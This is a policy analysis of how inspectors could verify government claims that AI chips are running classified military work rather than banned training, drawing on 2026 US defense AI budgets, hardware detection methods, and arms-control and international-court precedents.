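In April 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) asked Congress for $46.0 billion to build AI infrastructure, much of it government-owned. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes regional computing centers, portable units in containers and a "strategic training core", without giving the number of chips or dividing the money between training and inference. It covers another $2.4 billion, for "AI-enabled deterrence", in one sentence and a note that the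 details are classified. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a related plan to spend $29.5 billion on high-security data centers at several sites and the first chips to fill them. This figure probably overlaps with the $46.0 billion, so inspectors should not add the two.

The government may never spend this money. The $46.0 billion was part of a $350 billion package that needed separate approval from Congress. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators in charge of spending were already doubtful in June. In November the chair of the House Armed Services Committee said the package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). A Senate plan would move nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the regular budget, but the plan prioritizes missile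 defense, drones and munitions.

In May 2026, unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for spy agencies. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the story, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), Congress still had to agree, and the administration was redirecting $800 million to get some capacity sooner. The agencies ran their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud. They could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT because they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of power. In July, CoreWeave and Leidos announced another classified cloud for intelligence and defense customers (Constantin, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, 2026).

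Commercial models have spread quickly on classified networks. Anthropic was once the only major AI company with products there, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Martin's (2026) *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon signed agreements with seven others on May 1, 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) soon reported that eight companies had approval for networks that carry secret and more sensitive data. In Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, a senior official says that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified systems from Anthropic's models to competitors' models.

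Budgets give only a rough estimate of the number of chips. If half the money goes to buildings, power and staff, $9 billion would buy around 144,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, so the capacity could be considerably higher.

### Running, adapting and training

These sums could pay for very different activities. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first find out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Adapting an existing model by training it a little further falls between the two.

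Most of the American use on public record is inference. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a service that runs the company's models in a classified cloud, with OpenAI's safety software and help from its security-cleared engineers. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also has a major role in testing companies' new models for the government. Testing mostly means running a model and examining what it does.

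The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that military models could previously read classified documents but not learn from them. Under the new plan, a company would train a copy of its model on classified data in an accredited data center, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the resulting models would be separate military versions.

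Adaptation can take very little compute or enough to break an agreement. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. The MIRI draft's ban starts lower for further training of models that predate the agreement, at 10^23 FLOP instead of 10^24. For such a model with 100 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives:

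| Classified text used for adaptation | Training compute | Status under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Free |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval in advance |
| 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned, because the model predates the agreement |

A ministry that claims only to have "fine-tuned an existing model" has therefore not shown that it complied.

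### Five questions about a claim

Take a longer version of the invented case. Inspectors review the same data center, with its 20,000 H100s, over 90 days, and 12 percent of the work is unexplained. The government says that an intelligence agency was running existing models. Inspectors could ask, in this order:

1. How large is the gap?
2. Did the government name the site and the user before anyone noticed the gap?
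3. Do the chips, network, power use and staff suit the kind of work claimed?
4. Do budgets and purchases fit?
5. Has the claim stayed the same?

The size comes first because it determines how much the rest matters:

20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × 12% ≈ 5.2 million chip-hours

That is about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 18 times the MIRI draft's threshold for the ban, at the speed assumed throughout of 9.9 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip. It is equivalent to 2,400 chips running continuously. The FLOP figure is a rough estimate because utilization varies.

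If the agreement has a rule on advance notice, the second question is easy to answer. Without such a rule, inspectors can look for earlier evidence of the work. The Philadelphia Inquirer explains that American data centers for classified clouds are physically separate from ordinary ones and follow stricter security rules, and that companies cannot convert a commercial site quickly. A real classified hall should therefore have had building plans, a security accreditation and a separate network before the inspectors asked. If the agency's 2,400 chips were in an ordinary hall with commercial customers, the government would have to explain why it considered that hall secure enough for classified work.

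Some work on unclassified networks is also sensitive, but the government can usually describe it in general terms. Fortune (2026) notes that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. A state that says all its military computing must be secret is claiming much more than the American pattern supports.

The equipment at a site can make a claim of classified use implausible. In the spring of 2026, for example, inspectors would have had good reason to doubt that the CIA was running the newest ChatGPT on thousands of Grace Blackwell chips, because the intelligence agencies were short of those chips. Equipment that fits the claim is weaker evidence, since the same chips can run either a military or a civilian model. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes how inspectors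 used neutron emissions to tell apart two Soviet missiles that had the same first stage, only one of which was banned. Military and civilian models have no such physical difference.

A site's staff may be more revealing. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research their agreement would restrict. If several dozen of them moved to a site that supposedly translated messages, inspectors should ask why. Finding only a few there would not be suspicious, since OpenAI sends engineers and safety researchers to help the Pentagon use finished models. Baker and colleagues point out that interviewing staff requires little new technology, but the value of the interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie.

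Suppliers, legislators and finance officials keep their own records, which makes it harder to invent spending after the fact. At 2025 prices, 2,400 H100s cost about $75 million. An agency with a yearly computing budget of $20 million could not have bought them, although it might have rented them for three months. A request for next year's budget also cannot explain chips that an agency used this year.

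But American records show how incomplete this evidence can be. The spy agencies' $9 billion request was secret until officials leaked it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes Pentagon contracts with AI companies that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. The Pentagon has also just failed its ninth audit, so its own accountants might struggle to match a payment to a group of chips.

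Inspectors can check whether what a government tells them is consistent with what it says publicly. OpenAI's early 2026 agreement did not cover the NSA, which would have needed a separate agreement. If the US government had claimed that the NSA was using chips for OpenAI's models under that agreement, the company's public statement would have contradicted the claim.

A government's account of its classified work can change for honest reasons. The Pentagon replaced its main AI supplier within months, and officials who lack access to a secret program may describe it wrongly at first. A change is more suspicious when it follows new evidence. Suppose a government says its chips are being used for translation, learns that inspectors have recorded heavy traffic between them, and then says they are being used to adapt a model. The government has probably changed its account to fit the evidence.

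Passing all five tests should reassure inspectors only a little. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of honest governments would pass, as would 60 percent of cheating governments that had prepared a cover story. If inspectors initially estimated a 10 percent chance of a banned run, a pass would lower it to about 7 percent and a failure would raise it to about 31 percent. A pass will be weak evidence whenever a cheater can prepare for the test. How to respond to a failure is a separate, legal question.

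### The least a government could disclose

Inspectors can't ask most of these questions if the government says only "classified". An agreement could require a short disclosure with every claim. For the 90-day case, it might read:

- **Agency:** the defense ministry's signals-intelligence service
- **Site:** Hall 3 of the declared data center
- **Period:** April 1 to June 29
- **Total compute:** 5.2 million chip-hours, or at most 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP
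- **Category:** running existing models
- **Statement:** "No training that this Agreement bans, or that required approval we did not obtain, took place on these chips," with an official's signature

The form leaves out the model's name, the data, the targets and the results. Inspectors can compare each item it does include with other evidence. For example, they can use the site and period to identify which meters and contracts to check, and the total prevents the government from using the same classified program to explain another gap later.

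The category should come from a fixed list, such as running existing models, adapting a model, training a new one, and computing unrelated to AI. "Intelligence support" would not be acceptable because it describes a purpose that could involve any of the four.

The official who signs the statement must have access to the whole program. Otherwise, the official could sign in good faith without knowing whether the statement is true, as an American diplomat might have done when giving an assurance about biodefense in 2001. The statement doesn't prove anything by itself, but it makes a named official responsible for a specific claim that a defector or document could later show to be false.

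Intelligence agencies would object that even this reveals too much, because a rival would learn where the chips are and that the service can use 2,400 of them at once. Confidential filing, as with declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, would keep the information from the public, but not from a rival that carried out the inspections itself. If the service's presence at the site were secret, the form could name only the parent ministry, though inspectors would then find it harder to check the budget.

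### Translation or training?

If the agency used an existing model to translate intercepted messages, as the government's category suggests, that would account for the whole gap in the 90-day case, but so would secretly training a new model.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. With a model of 100 billion parameters, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for roughly 90 trillion tokens, or a trillion a day. Chips are usually much less efficient at generating text than at training, so we assume a tenth of that, 100 billion tokens a day. If a typical message takes 1,000 tokens to read and another 1,000 to translate, the agency would have been translating 50 million messages a day.

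That might be believable for a large power that intercepts communications around the world, but it would be hard to believe of a small country with one listening station. The calculation also depends heavily on the model and how the agency uses it. If 100,000 employees each had AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that used a million tokens a day, they would account for the same amount.

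The training explanation fits the total equally well. The same compute could train a new model with 100 billion parameters on about 30 trillion tokens, or more than four models that each took as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. Adapting models within the draft's free limit would not fit the total, because the agency would have had to adapt a model more than 1,800 times in three months.

Since the total cannot decide between translation and training, inspectors would need evidence of how the chips worked:

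| Evidence | If the agency translated messages | If it trained a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Data entering the site | New messages every day | A very large dataset, much of it in place before the run |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Light | Heavy and regular, as groups combine their adjustments |
| Power use | Follows the flow of messages, or stays level if there is a backlog | Often rises and falls across thousands of chips at once |
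| Stored files | The same model throughout | Repeated saved copies of a changing model |
| Staff | Linguists, analysts, system operators | Researchers who design training runs and fix them when they fail |
| After the 90 days | The agency still needs the chips | The chips become free, and a new model may come into use |

Traffic between chips is probably the best evidence in the table that inspectors could measure without reading any secrets, though training methods that communicate less would weaken it. Power use is less reliable. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use and other physical signs among the unsolved research problems. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, since much of it is inference. The stored files would be the clearest evidence, but they are the most secret, so inspectors would need ways to test them without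 seeing them.

The agency may also have both translated messages and trained a banned model. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training new models, takes about 280,000 chip-hours. That is about 5 percent of the gap, and the 2,400 chips could complete it in just under five days. Even if inspectors confirmed that the agency spent 85 of the 90 days translating messages, which would make its claim look convincing, the other five days would be long enough for a banned run.

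That run would also be less than 1 percent of the data center's total computation over the 90 days. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and estimates may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. At a site this large, ordinary uncertainty about utilization could hide a banned run even without a claim of secrecy. A higher threshold would make the accounts more useful, but it would permit more capable models.

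### Why plausible claims will become easier to make

The plausibility of a classified-use claim depends on what people expect armed forces to do with AI, and those expectations are rising quickly. Under the same assumptions as before, the $800 million that the White House redirected to spy agencies would buy about 12,800 H100s. The missing 2,400 would be almost a fifth of that total, so an inspector could reasonably expect to find signs of a project that large in the agencies' plans. With larger budgets, the same 2,400 chips would become a negligible share, at less than 2 percent of what $9 billion would buy and about 0.3 percent of what $46.0 billion would.

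Demand could grow much further. One official told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes with a commercial chatbot at home would take four hours on government systems, where the military's unclassified AI platform did not yet let staff build agents. If the armed forces catch up with civilian users, each employee could use far more compute, and inspectors would have no good way to judge how much was excessive.

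The places where a state could hide training are also changing. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet but might later. The Pentagon's planned high-security data centers would not be secret, since the plans are public, but they would make it normal for a government to have large numbers of AI chips in buildings that outsiders cannot enter.

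An agreement could limit the effect of growth by requiring each state to declare its classified compute when it joins and to give notice of any increase. Inspectors would then compare a claim with the state's earlier figure, not with whatever a modern military might plausibly use. States would have a reason to overstate their first figures, so these would need to be checked against budgets and existing sites.

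A fixed baseline does not help against a state that builds a real program to cover a hidden one. In the 90-day case, the government could set up a real translation service in Hall 3, with a contract, a security accreditation, hundreds of linguists and a matching budget. It could announce all of this in advance and never change its account. The chips would translate messages for 85 days and train a banned model during the other five. The government could answer all five questions truthfully and lie only in the signed statement. It would also give up little by running the service, because it would want the translations anyway.

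Facilities for adapting models would provide even better cover. A site like the Pentagon's proposed training core would have good reason to connect its chips with fast links, employ training researchers and store large datasets, all of which might look suspicious at a translation center. A banned training run there might differ from a permitted one only in how long it lasted.

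## Checking a claim without exposing the secret

A well-prepared government can pass every plausibility test and still be lying, so inspectors eventually need evidence from the chips themselves. In the 90-day case, the government says that an intelligence agency used 5.2 million chip-hours in Hall 3 to run existing models. Inspectors only have to learn whether the chips did any banned training, not whose messages the agency translated or even whether it translated any.

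The difficulty of checking a claim depends on what the agency says it did. If it says it only ran existing models, any training would contradict the claim, so a method that detects training is enough. If it says it adapted a model, inspectors expect to find some training and must measure how much there was.

### Managed access

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site in another member country. The host has no right to refuse, but Part X of the treaty's verification annex lets it control what inspectors see. Under this arrangement, called managed access, the host may:

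- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment, stores and displays, and log off computers
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present
- have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to resolve the concern in some other way.

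The treaty's confidentiality annex protects what inspectors learn. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own military sites from the late 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty. In these exercises, a host that had prepared could usually protect its secrets and still show inspectors enough to address a suspicion. The exercises were easier than a real inspection, though, because the host and the inspectors were on the same side. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, argues that states don't use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. It proposes that anomalies in compute records should trigger AI inspections automatically,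 so that no government has to make the accusation.

Covering equipment would achieve little in a data center, because a rack of chips looks the same whatever it computes. The rule on samples is a better model. The OPCW's portable analyzers can run in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals on an agreed list, so a factory can hand over a sample without revealing its recipe. A compute agreement would need an instrument that examines secret records and reports only evidence of banned training.

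Those records would also need to be made while the chips were working, since the chips show nothing afterward. Under Part X, the host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. In that time, the agency's 2,400 chips could nearly finish a banned run.

### The warhead precedent

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on a similar instrument for decades. American and Russian treaties have mostly verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers rather than of warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of checking a warhead without revealing its design.

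In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could inspect material from dismantled weapons. A container might hold a plutonium part whose shape and exact mass were secret. The IAEA employs people from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to help others build weapons. The partners therefore planned to put an information barrier between the detectors and the inspectors:

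1. Detectors measure the radiation from the closed container.
2. A computer in a shielded box works out whether the container holds plutonium, whether it is weapon-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount.
3. The inspectors see a green or red light for each question. The box does not show them the measurements.

It is difficult to make a box that both sides trust. Inspectors worry that it will show a green light regardless of what is in the container, and the host worries that it will store or transmit what it measured. Each side has reason to suspect a box built by the other. The host also will not let anyone take the box away for examination after it has measured a secret. One partial solution is to make several identical boxes and let the inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take apart.

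The initiative ended in 2002. The partners had drafted a model agreement, but neither country put it into force. Political interest had faded in Washington and Moscow, and engineers had not fully settled how both sides could trust the equipment, a problem that remains today. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that thirty years of research has produced mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

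*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome before it happens. That is true of predicting what a model will do, but it is easier to tell whether chips are being used for training, because training has physical effects.

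### Methods for a secret data center

No AI agreement uses any of the following methods, and all but the interviews need more development:

| Method | What it can show | What it may leak | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | Whether chips were training | When the site was busy, and possibly details of the model | Early tests |
| Network taps | Whether the records an agency produces later are genuine | The volume of traffic | Ordinary taps are on sale, but nobody has built a version that rivals could both trust |
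| Jointly secured cluster | Whether a sample of the work was permitted | Very little, if the output stays short | Design only |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran on which data | Only the agreed result, unless the chip has a flaw | In commercial use, but not secure enough against a rival state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether a declared computation followed a rule | Often the general design of the model | Research |
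| Interviews | What employees know | Identities, and anything people let slip | Usable now |

### Power sensors

Training repeats a cycle that ends with an update to the model, so a chip's electric current follows a different pattern during training than during inference.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most relevant test so far. Kimpson attached a current sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Kimpson trained the detector only on declared work, which meant the chip was running a small model or sitting idle, and it raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed into declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work, it raised one false alarm, while the chip was idle.

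One advantage of this design at a secret site is that inspectors need no examples of the training they are looking for. Detectors that learn from such examples can fail on unfamiliar workloads. Kimpson describes two earlier tests of such detectors. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip's current and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, on families of models that their detector had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), used the chip's own reports of its activity. They collected more than 1,400 labeled records totaling over 100 hours, including 59 training workloads disguised as something else. Their detector reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip. In both tests, however, detection fell below 50 percent against certain disguises that the detectors had not learned from.

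Kimpson's detector relies on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, made beforehand on the agency's chips. Without one, the detector can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can test it with known training, but this exposes only some of the failures. The detector was also tested on a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and not against an operator who adapts to it.

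False alarms would be a serious problem at full scale. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study that measured how often power-based methods raise them. Kimpson has since provided a figure for one chip. If it held for the 2,400 chips in Hall 3, inspectors would get about 6,500 false alarms a day:

2,400 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 6,500

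That estimate is shaky because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off many sensors together. A meter covering many chips avoids some of the difficulty. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a passive meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in declared inference, provided the training is synchronous, meaning the chips update the model in step.

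Detailed readings from either kind of sensor can be sensitive, even though neither reads messages. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers have used such signals to recover the architecture and weights of neural networks. The agency would want a sealed box to receive the readings and pass on only the alarms, which again raises the question of who builds the box. Kimpson's sensor sits outside the chip, where inspectors can own and examine it. Readings from the chip itself are harder to trust because the operator could falsify them.

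A power sensor is useful for checking an agency's claim that it only ran existing models. It is much less useful for checking a claim of permitted adaptation, because it would correctly detect training but not show whether the total amount of training had crossed a threshold.

### Network taps and a jointly secured cluster

Measuring the training requires a look at the records, and Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, has proposed a way to do this without letting inspectors read them. Like the fingerprinting proposal in the first section, the design relies on hashes, which are short numbers that a computer calculates from data. Nobody can work backward from a hash to the data, but any change to the data produces a different hash. The system works as follows:

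1. Taps on the network cables calculate hashes of all data that enters or leaves a group of chips. Only the hashes leave the building, and both sides store them.
2. The agency keeps the original data. It recalculates the hashes to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. Weeks or months later, inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
4. The agency feeds the matching data into a small, isolated cluster inside its own building. If the data is missing or does not match the hash, the agency has failed the check.
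5. The cluster reruns the work and tests whether it was permitted. It releases only a brief result.

*If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar result as a signed message that a particular question and answer was "within-treaty".

The cluster contains at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the agency, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All of them receive the same data, and no result leaves unless they agree. Cankaya proposes this to solve the problem that troubled the Trilateral Initiative, which was the need for a box that both sides trust. Here each side relies on its own computers and can see everything the others send out. Both must still inspect the glass fibers that split the signals, but those contain no electronics.

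Random checks can be surprisingly effective. If a certain share of the records comes from a banned run, then:

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − share)^number of checks

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 5.4 percent of the agency's 5.2 million chip-hours. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, 54 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of hitting the run at least once. Plausibility tests could miss five days of training among 85 days of translation, but random checks would be much more likely to catch it. If inspectors sampled from the whole data center, the same run would be about 0.65 percent of the work, and they would need around 460 checks for the same chance of finding it.

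These figures hold only if the hashes cover everything the chips did and the cluster correctly identifies any banned training it checks. Full coverage is easier for inference than for training. Cankaya would draw a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips, so Hall 3 might need about ten boundaries. A permitted training run could need one boundary around all its chips, or taps on the much faster links between them. Rerunning the work is also difficult because different chips round numbers differently. Cankaya reports reproducing those rounding errors exactly in software, but for a model with only 4 billion parameters.

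Outsiders would learn very little from the hashes. The agency would still dislike having to keep data that it might prefer to delete for as long as inspectors could ask about it, and having computers supplied by a rival process some of that data inside its own facilities. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits from the cluster could matter, and leaves open how many faults and retries the agency should tolerate, since each could leak a little information.

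Companies already use network taps widely. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for instance, monitors its network with 60 devices. But nobody has built Cankaya's full system, which is still only described in a working draft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to demonstrate its similar tap. Testing it against a determined state would presumably take much longer.

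### Confidential computing and mathematical proofs

Some chips already support confidential computing, which means they can protect data from the machine's owner and produce a signed statement of which program they ran. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. In an April 2026 Lawfare article, Harack makes the optimistic case that one state can run an agreed program on its private data and the other can be certain of the result without seeing the data.

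That certainty depends on whether the chip can be trusted. A Chinese intelligence agency has little reason to trust an American chip with its secrets, and the US government has as little reason to believe a statement signed by a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that chips would need another two to five years of development before they could resist a capable state trying to avoid being caught. Baker and colleagues add that states may have to replace existing chips that are not secure enough.

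*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) shows how such a system might handle questions that a simple program can't answer. An AI auditor inside a protected part of a chip reads private files and answers questions about them, but only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The system also limits the number of questions, which caps the leakage at about 80 bits per session. Eighty bits is tiny compared with a trained model, but enough to encode a ten-letter word. An agency could accept this leakage if the secret were a huge file, but would be more cautious if it were the name of a city.

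Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. They show mathematically that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. A ministry might use one to prove that a training run stayed below 10^22 FLOP. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system that produces proofs throughout a training run, and they expect it to slow training by less than 10 percent. They estimate that a usable proof of concept is about three years away and list thirteen open problems.

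Existing methods take far longer to prove a computation than a chip takes to run it. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, which the chip could compute in under a second. Methods like this also usually require the model's architecture to be public. A proof covers only the computation a ministry chooses to declare, so inspectors would still need meters or taps to show that the chips did nothing else.

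### Interviews with cleared staff

People who work in Hall 3 know whether it trains models, and inspectors could interview them today, though accomplices might lie.

The MIRI draft provides for interviews with researchers who have worked on or close to restricted topics, and lets the researcher's own government oversee the interviews. It also allows the United States and China to place auditors in selected high-risk organizations. A government official who sits in on an interview can stop the researcher from revealing too much, but may make it harder for the researcher to admit a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs as a separate source of information, which would let staff report privately.

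The list of employees may be the most damaging leak, because it would give a rival intelligence service the names of everyone who works on intercepted messages. The agency could instead give inspectors a numbered list of roles and let them choose whom to interview. An agreed set of questions, such as whether the employee ever saw a new model in training, would keep the interviews away from targets and methods.

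### Sensitive sites in the MIRI draft

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous verification at every declared cluster. Under paragraph 5, the agreement's technical body would choose the methods for each site based on how likely the site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Military sites could therefore have more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors.

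Inspectors have worked at a distance before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they stood guard outside certain factories and could weigh and scan vehicles leaving them, but could not enter the buildings. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA collects encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors.

Paragraph 5 doesn't exempt sensitive sites from verification. Under paragraph 3, if the available methods can't give enough assurance that chips are not doing banned work, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors or approved equipment must confirm that they stay off.

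Together, the two paragraphs would put armed forces in a difficult position today. Secret sites would rely most on automated monitoring, the least mature kind, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect current remote monitoring to have security flaws. A ministry that refused to admit foreign inspectors might therefore have to shut down its chips. Few ministries would accept that, and a technical body under political pressure might decide that weak equipment was good enough.

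Lighter inspection could also attract cheaters and, as Scher and colleagues worry, look unfair to other states. Negotiators could answer both objections by holding every site to the same standard, such as a 95 percent chance of detecting a run of 10^24 FLOP within a month, while letting the methods vary. A country could then choose sealed equipment over foreign visitors at its commercial data centers too, if the equipment met the standard.

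### Does better analysis always leak more?

Daley's warning about what a rival could learn from compliance data applies to all of these methods. Daley argues that better analysis makes the problem worse, because an AI system that is better at finding violations will also be better at finding secrets.

The argument is strongest for raw data. Kimpson's sensor takes about 200,000 readings a second, which produces roughly 35 gigabytes a day from one chip. A rival that stored such recordings from Hall 3 could analyze them again with every new generation of AI. The argument is much weaker for an instrument that reports "no banned training" once a month. Better analysis can't recover the agency's messages from that report, or from hashes unless someone breaks the mathematics behind them. If the equipment works as intended, the short form that accompanies a classified-use claim would reveal more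 than the technical check, because the form names a site, a period and a number of chip-hours.

Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system must keep the compliance result separate from everything else, and the inspected state must be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Cankaya's design tries to meet this requirement by showing the agency every bit that leaves. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state. Because even short answers can reveal more when combined, Daley wants tests of what a rival could learn from repeated questions and from combining the answers with other intelligence.

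Daley is right that technology can't determine how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Inspectors of Hall 3 would face a similar choice. With 54 random checks they would have a 95 percent chance of catching a banned run, and with 83 a 99 percent chance. The 29 extra checks would send more of the agency's secret records through a cluster that contains a rival's computers.

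## Deciding who must prove what, and what follows a refusal

Some claims will stay unresolved however good the checks are. In the 90-day case, the agency might refuse to let inspectors sample its records from Hall 3, or it might blame a faulty disk when a sample doesn't match its hash. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the claim.

The decision depends partly on who bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and on the standard of proof, which is how sure the judge must be. It also depends on whether the judge may draw an adverse inference, which means treating a party's refusal to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt its case. International courts have ruled inconsistently on these points in disputes over military secrets.

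### Britain's secret orders in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and sailors died. Neither government would explain itself to the International Court of Justice (1949). Albania said it knew nothing about the mines, and Britain would not show the court its naval orders.

Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help, but the court required more certainty for such a serious charge. The court also refused to presume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters. But it recognized that a state with exclusive control of a place also controls the evidence there, so it allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

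Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire at passing ships, and it never protested about the mines after learning of them. The court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers at the post saw and heard it. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours, at times within about 500 meters of the shore. The court voted eleven to five to hold Albania responsible, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

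Albania complained in turn that the British ships had come to intimidate it and to study its coastal defenses. One commander's report on those defenses mentioned orders called XCU. The court asked for the orders, but Britain withheld them, citing naval secrecy, and British witnesses declined to answer questions about them. The court drew no adverse inference from these refusals. It judged the ships by their conduct and found the passage lawful, noting that their guns were in the normal position and that they did not fire even after the explosions.

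Inspectors of Hall 3 could use the court's reasoning about Albania. They could not presume a banned run just because the government controlled the chips, but they could infer one from heavy traffic between chips, a team of training researchers and a new model that appeared soon afterward, taken together. The court's lenient treatment of Britain is a less useful guide, because the court could do without the orders Britain withheld when so many people had seen what the ships did. Hall 3 had no outside witnesses to what its chips did.

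### Letting one judge read the secret

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) was much stricter in 1997. Its prosecutor wanted Croatian military documents for the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander. Croatia replied that each state determines its own security needs, and cited Britain's refusal in the Corfu Channel case. According to the ICTY press release *Subpoena issue* (1997), the appeals judges quashed the subpoenas to Croatia and its defense minister but left the prosecutor free to seek a binding order against Croatia.

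The judges ruled against Croatia on secrecy. They pointed out that the International Court of Justice had only been allowed to ask for documents, while the tribunal's statute obliged states to comply and made no exception for security. They added that war crimes trials often depend on military documents, so a state that could withhold them at will could defeat the tribunal's purpose.

The judges still wanted to protect real secrets, and suggested a procedure:

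1. The tribunal considers whether the state is acting in good faith, including how well it has cooperated before.
2. A single judge reads the documents in closed session, without the other side and without a transcript. The state supplies the translations, so that no tribunal translator sees the originals.
3. The judge returns any document that is irrelevant, or whose relevance matters less than its secrecy.
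4. The state may black out parts of the rest if a senior official signs an explanation.

In exceptional cases, a state acting in good faith could withhold one or two very sensitive documents of little relevance, but a minister had to explain why, and the judge could reject the explanation.

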